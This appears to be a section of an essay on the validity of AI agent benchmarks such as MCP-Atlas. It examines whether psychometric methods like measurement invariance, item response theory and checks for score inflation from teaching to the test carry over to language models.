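A score that predicts results on another benchmark may still not predict useful work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that agent leaderboards should be judged by how well their rankings forecast rankings on new material, and proposes testing this on held-out tasks, across subsets of tasks and under adversarial conditions. It also asserts that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment, which may be true, but it leaves the empirical validation to future research. No published study seems to relate scores on MCP-Atlas, or any similar benchmark, to how well the same models did real jobs.

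Such a study could be fairly simple. A company could give 20 models the same 200 past requests from its staff, restore its records after each run, and have employees who don't know which model did the work decide whether they would have accepted it. The pass rate on MCP-Atlas should predict the acceptance rate, and should predict it better for requests that need tools than for those that don't, such as editing a letter.

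The harder test is whether MCP-Atlas improves on a prediction from general ability. Suppose the MCP-Atlas pass rate and a general index each correlate 0.70 with the acceptance rate, and 0.90 with each other. The index alone would explain 49% of the variance in acceptance, and adding the pass rate would raise this to 52%. A firm that already had the index would therefore predict acceptance only slightly better by adding MCP-Atlas. The improvement would be larger if the two scores were less correlated, or if MCP-Atlas identified models like o3 Pro whose tool use lags behind their other abilities.

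A correlation across 20 models also overstates how much the score helps a buyer. Most firms choose from a shortlist of strong models with similar pass rates, and a test that predicts well across pass rates from 40% to 82% may predict poorly between 76% and 82%. The company in the example should report the result for its shortlist separately and test those models on more requests each, because smaller differences take more requests to detect.

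## Do validity methods made for people apply to AI models?

Psychologists developed factor analysis, item response theory and the multitrait-multimethod matrix to study people, and AI benchmarks usually have a different purpose. *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), by Ye, Jin and colleagues, reviews research that gives psychological tests to language models and contrasts psychometrics with benchmarking. Psychometricians start from a trait that they believe causes the answers and write a fairly small set of carefully checked items to measure it. Benchmark developers start from a task, collect as many items as they can and average the results. A benchmark can score a single model, while most psychometric statistics need a large sample of test takers.

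MCP-Atlas was built like a benchmark, but its term "tool-use competency" is the kind of name psychologists give to a trait. Critics could make several good arguments against holding the benchmark to psychometric standards.

### Few models, many relatives

A psychologist can check whether two tests agree by giving both to 500 unrelated people. An evaluator may have only 20 models, which come from a handful of companies and were trained on much the same text. If every Claude model does well on both tests and every Gemini model does badly on both, the correlation will be high, but it will effectively be based on a comparison of two companies.

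In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong answers. Random choice is a weak baseline, because people answering independently are also drawn to the same tempting wrong answers.

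In a second set of 349 models, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. Leading models from rival companies may therefore be less independent than they look.

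*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate how similar the models are, because an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

If models from the same family were so similar that 20 models provided only as much information as eight independent ones, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 would widen from 0.55–0.92 to 0.22–0.96.

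This is a serious problem for any statistic that treats the models as a sample, such as a correlation between two tests. It hardly affects the margin of error on a pass rate, because that sample consists of tasks. Finding out whether Claude Opus 5 would beat Qwen3.8 on new tasks of the same kind doesn't require a large population of unrelated models.

Human test takers aren't fully independent either. Pupils in one class share a teacher, and education researchers allow for that in their calculations. Evaluators can do something similar by checking whether two tests still agree among models from a single developer, and whether they still agree when each developer is left out in turn. If developers don't disclose how their models are related, evaluators can look for clues in the outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes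 a method called PhyloLM, which treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as its version of that gene. The method then calculates a genetic distance between models from how much their versions differ.

Experiments on a single model avoid the problem of having few models to compare. For example, removing a model's search tool shows how much the tool contributed to its score.

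### Does the trait exist in models?

Psychologists infer a trait like extraversion from how people's answers correlate, and a model's answers may correlate differently. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait without revalidating the test for models.

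Personality questionnaires provide the clearest examples. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes a study in which three models took a standard five-trait personality inventory. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers didn't form the five expected groups. The usual statistic for internal consistency could still look acceptable. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behaviour.

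Ability tests that are valid for people may not be valid for models. Alaa and colleagues point out that medical licensing exams have been refined over decades by observing people, and they see no compelling reason to assume the exams serve the same purpose for models. A student who passes has usually also spent time with patients, whereas a model can answer textbook questions without any of the skills people tend to acquire while learning the material.

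The objection is weaker for MCP-Atlas than for a questionnaire, because the model has to do the work rather than describe itself. The idea of tool-use competency also doesn't depend on patterns in human scores. Lin argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Describing what a model does under stated conditions needs the least evidence, claiming that it simulates people needs more, and claiming that it explains how people think needs the most. A claim about tool use can be of the first kind, but Lin still wants evidence of construct validity before anyone gives the behaviour a psychological label.

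Evaluators can't assume that skills that go together in people also go together in models. An office worker who can combine sales figures from three databases will almost certainly notice if one of the databases is empty. A model might not, so a benchmark has to test both skills. Some useful constructs, such as how well a model keeps track of ten simultaneous tool calls, may have no close human equivalent.

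### Measurement invariance

Even if all models have some degree of tool-use competency, a test may measure it differently in different groups of models. A test has measurement invariance if people or models with the same ability have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. For a task that a model either passes or fails, this means:

- P(pass | ability, group) = P(pass | ability)

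Invariance fails when an Anthropic model and a Google model of equal ability have different chances of passing the same task. Invariance allows the two developers' models to differ in average ability. If Anthropic's models are better with tools than Google's, they should pass more tasks.

Sühr and colleagues explain this with a simple equation for the score on one item:

- item score = α + λ × ability + error

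Here λ is how much the score rises with ability, and α is the baseline score. If λ differs between two groups, the item is a better indicator of ability in one group than in the other. If only α differs, one group scores higher than the other at the same ability. Both must be the same across groups to compare their averages fairly.

MCP-Atlas would violate measurement invariance if two model families were equally good at using tools but one passed more tasks because it habitually states the intermediate facts that earn credit under its rubrics.

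A claim that a model uses tools as well as an average office worker would also require invariance between humans and models, because a score of 80% would have to reflect the same ability in both. A leaderboard that only compares models does not need this kind of invariance.

Testers look for violations by analysing differential item functioning, which compares how equally able members of two groups do on each item. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) did this for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. They sorted models into three bands by estimated ability to refuse, then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect.

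A handful of the 398 prompts showed differences between developers, but most of these disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on their ability with the relevant kind of prompt, such as direct requests or requests for copyrighted text, instead of on overall ability. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore have come from combining separate abilities into one score. On answers held back from the analysis, a statistical model with three abilities gave the actual results a typical probability of 77%, compared with 72% for the best one-ability model.

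The same analysis would be hard to do for MCP-Atlas. Stewart and colleagues included only developers with at least eight models, and no developer has more than six in Bandi and colleagues' May 2026 results. The method can also miss bias that affects every task. If rubrics penalize terse answers on every task, terse models get low totals, so the analysis matches them with weaker models and each task looks fair. To find this kind of bias, evaluators would have to match models on a separate measure, such as a tool-use test that a program scores from database records.

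In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested how much such differences affect rankings, using hundreds of models from five families on five question-answering benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark on which equally able models from different families differed least, then ranked the models again. The overall order barely changed. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% when they used random halves of similar content and difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, these pairs swapped no more often than with random halves. No family consistently gained from the change.

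Zheng and Yang's result is a reason to distrust very small leads, even on a benchmark with thousands of questions, though they don't claim that the selected half is a better test. MCP-Atlas has only 1,000 tasks, and nobody seems to have checked whether its small leads would remain after a similar change.

### Training towards the test

When a school's reputation depends on an exam, teachers can raise marks by teaching the subject better, which also improves pupils' knowledge. They can also spend more time on topics that always come up and neglect the rest, or coach pupils in exam technique, such as how to eliminate wrong answers. Score inflation is the part of a rise in marks that doesn't reflect better knowledge of the subject. A common way to detect it is to compare the rise with results on a second exam in the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

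AI developers have similar options. They can train a model to work with many unfamiliar tools, or only to look things up. They can also train it to state every intermediate fact, which would raise its MCP-Atlas score without making it better at using tools. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns that training guided by a benchmark may become "teaching to the test" if the benchmark doesn't measure the capability developers care about.

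A benchmark's mix of tasks affects which training raises scores most. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so training on law can raise the total much more than training on chemistry. On MCP-Atlas, 155 tasks need Oxylabs and 40 need Google Workspace. If training gets a model to pass another fifth of the tasks in each group, its score rises by 3.1 points from the Oxylabs tasks and 0.8 from the Google Workspace tasks.

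A model that has learned to write for rubrics will do better on both the public and private tasks, so comparing its scores on the two wouldn't reveal that it was coached in the format.

Coaching can change what a score predicts from one release to the next. Suppose last year's best model passed 75% of MCP-Atlas and 60% of a fresh set of similar tasks, and that each extra point on MCP-Atlas usually went with one extra point on the fresh tasks. This year's best model passes 87% of MCP-Atlas, so a buyer would expect it to pass 72% of the fresh tasks, but it passes only 63%. The nine-point gap would be score inflation, provided that the fresh tasks test the same skills. If they also involved editing records, the gap might reflect a skill that MCP-Atlas doesn't cover.

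Schools face the same problem, but a developer can train a new model on vast numbers of practice tasks within months. Evidence of validity therefore needs a date and a list of the models it covers. Lin similarly argues that researchers have to establish reliability again for each new version of a model.

Another remedy is to train all the models further on the test task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. Sühr and colleagues mention research that used this approach. It works only for models that outsiders can train. It also measures what a model could do after practice, which may matter little to someone who plans to use the model as sold.

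Some researchers would rely on a benchmark's ranking of models and ignore the scores. When others rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the accuracy figures changed but the order of the models held up. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but add that the rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. The models on MCP-Atlas haven't, so uneven coaching could distort their order as well as their scores.

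### Is expected success enough?

An engineer might reply that none of this requires a hidden ability. A firm wants to know how often a model will succeed at the firm's own jobs, and it can calculate that directly:

- expected success = the sum, over all kinds of job, of (share of jobs × success rate)

On a behavioural reading, a score summarizes what a model does on a defined set of jobs. If 60% of the jobs are look-ups that the model gets right 90% of the time, 30% are edits it gets right 70% of the time, and 10% are refunds it gets right 40% of the time, its expected success rate is 54 + 21 + 4, or 79%. This reading doesn't assume that an attribute called tool-use competency exists, so Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that the attribute cause the scores doesn't apply.

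The behavioural reading is enough when the firm can list or sample its jobs, the test conditions match those at work and the jobs won't change much. A firm with a log of past requests could draw 300 at random and run the model on them. If the model succeeded on 240, its estimated success rate would be 80%, give or take 4.5 points. The firm would still need accurate marking and a fair sample, but it wouldn't need factor analysis.

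Salaudeen and colleagues make room for this approach by tying validity to the claim. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which people can observe directly, from claims about a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. Applied to an MCP-Atlas score of 80%, their distinction looks like this:

| Claim | What it is about | Main evidence needed |
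|---|---|---|
| The model would pass about 80% of new tasks written in the same way | The same criterion that the test measured | The tasks are a fair sample, and the result holds for new ones |
| A firm's staff would accept most of its answers to their questions | A different criterion | MCP-Atlas scores predict acceptance by staff |
| The model has a high level of tool-use competency | A construct | All of this, plus evidence about the structure of the scores and how they relate to other tests |

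The word "competency" belongs in the last row because it suggests that the model's skill explains why it passed, and that the model would also cope with tools and requests unlike those in the test, such as a new accounting program. Saying only that a model passes 80% of a fixed set of tasks makes no claim about unfamiliar tools. Scale AI is not the only company to make the broader kind of claim. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a 2024 announcement in which Anthropic used τ-bench as a proxy for "agentic tool use".

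People would still need evidence if they changed the name but kept making the same inference. A buyer who uses a list of "MCP-Atlas pass rates" to pick a model for invoices still assumes that ability at look-ups carries over to payments. The behavioural reading also stops helping when a firm replaces its software, because its old log no longer represents the work. The firm then has to run new tests or rely on a more general skill.

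### Which methods carry over?

| Method | Does it work for models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing test content with a blueprint | Yes, unchanged | It requires a definition and a list of tasks, but no test takers |
| Studying how test takers reach their answers | Yes, unchanged | The harness logs make it easier than with people |
| Margins of error across tasks | Yes, unchanged | The tasks are the sample |
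| Correlations with other tests | With changed assumptions | Related models provide less information than their number suggests |
| Item response theory and factor analysis | With changed assumptions | There are few models and many tasks, the reverse of the usual situation |
| Tests of measurement invariance | With changed assumptions | Groups are small, and a bias that affects every task is invisible without an outside measure |
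| Percentile norms | No | Nobody has defined the population of models |
| Validity evidence from human test takers | No | Skills may combine differently in models |

Item response theory can still be useful if evaluators check how reliable its estimates are. Estimates for individual items are poor with 30 test takers, according to research cited in *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), and MCP-Atlas has published results for only 20 models. The suggested check is to simulate results from the fitted statistical model, refit it to the simulated data and see whether it recovers the same values. If a task's estimated difficulty varies widely between simulations, the original estimate is unreliable.

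Evaluators can also relax the assumption that models differ only in overall ability. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a method that adds a map to the Rasch model. Each AI model and each question has a position on the map, and the distance between a model and a question affects the chance of a correct answer. The map can show that two models with similar total scores do well on different questions, but estimating the positions would take many more models than MCP-Atlas has.

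Percentile norms fail for a more basic reason. A pupil's percentile is meaningful because it compares the pupil with a defined group, such as all the 12-year-olds in a country. Sühr and colleagues ask what the equivalent group would be for models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, many of them built on the same few originals. A model that ranks fifth out of 20 is in the top quarter, but if someone adds 20 weak variants of an old model to the list, the fifth-ranked model moves into the top eighth without having improved.

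Running one model many times doesn't create a population. Lin gives the example of researchers who treat 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people, which makes their margins of error far too narrow. A thousand runs of Claude Opus 5 would measure its performance precisely, but they wouldn't show whether models that are good with tools also tend to be good at mathematics.
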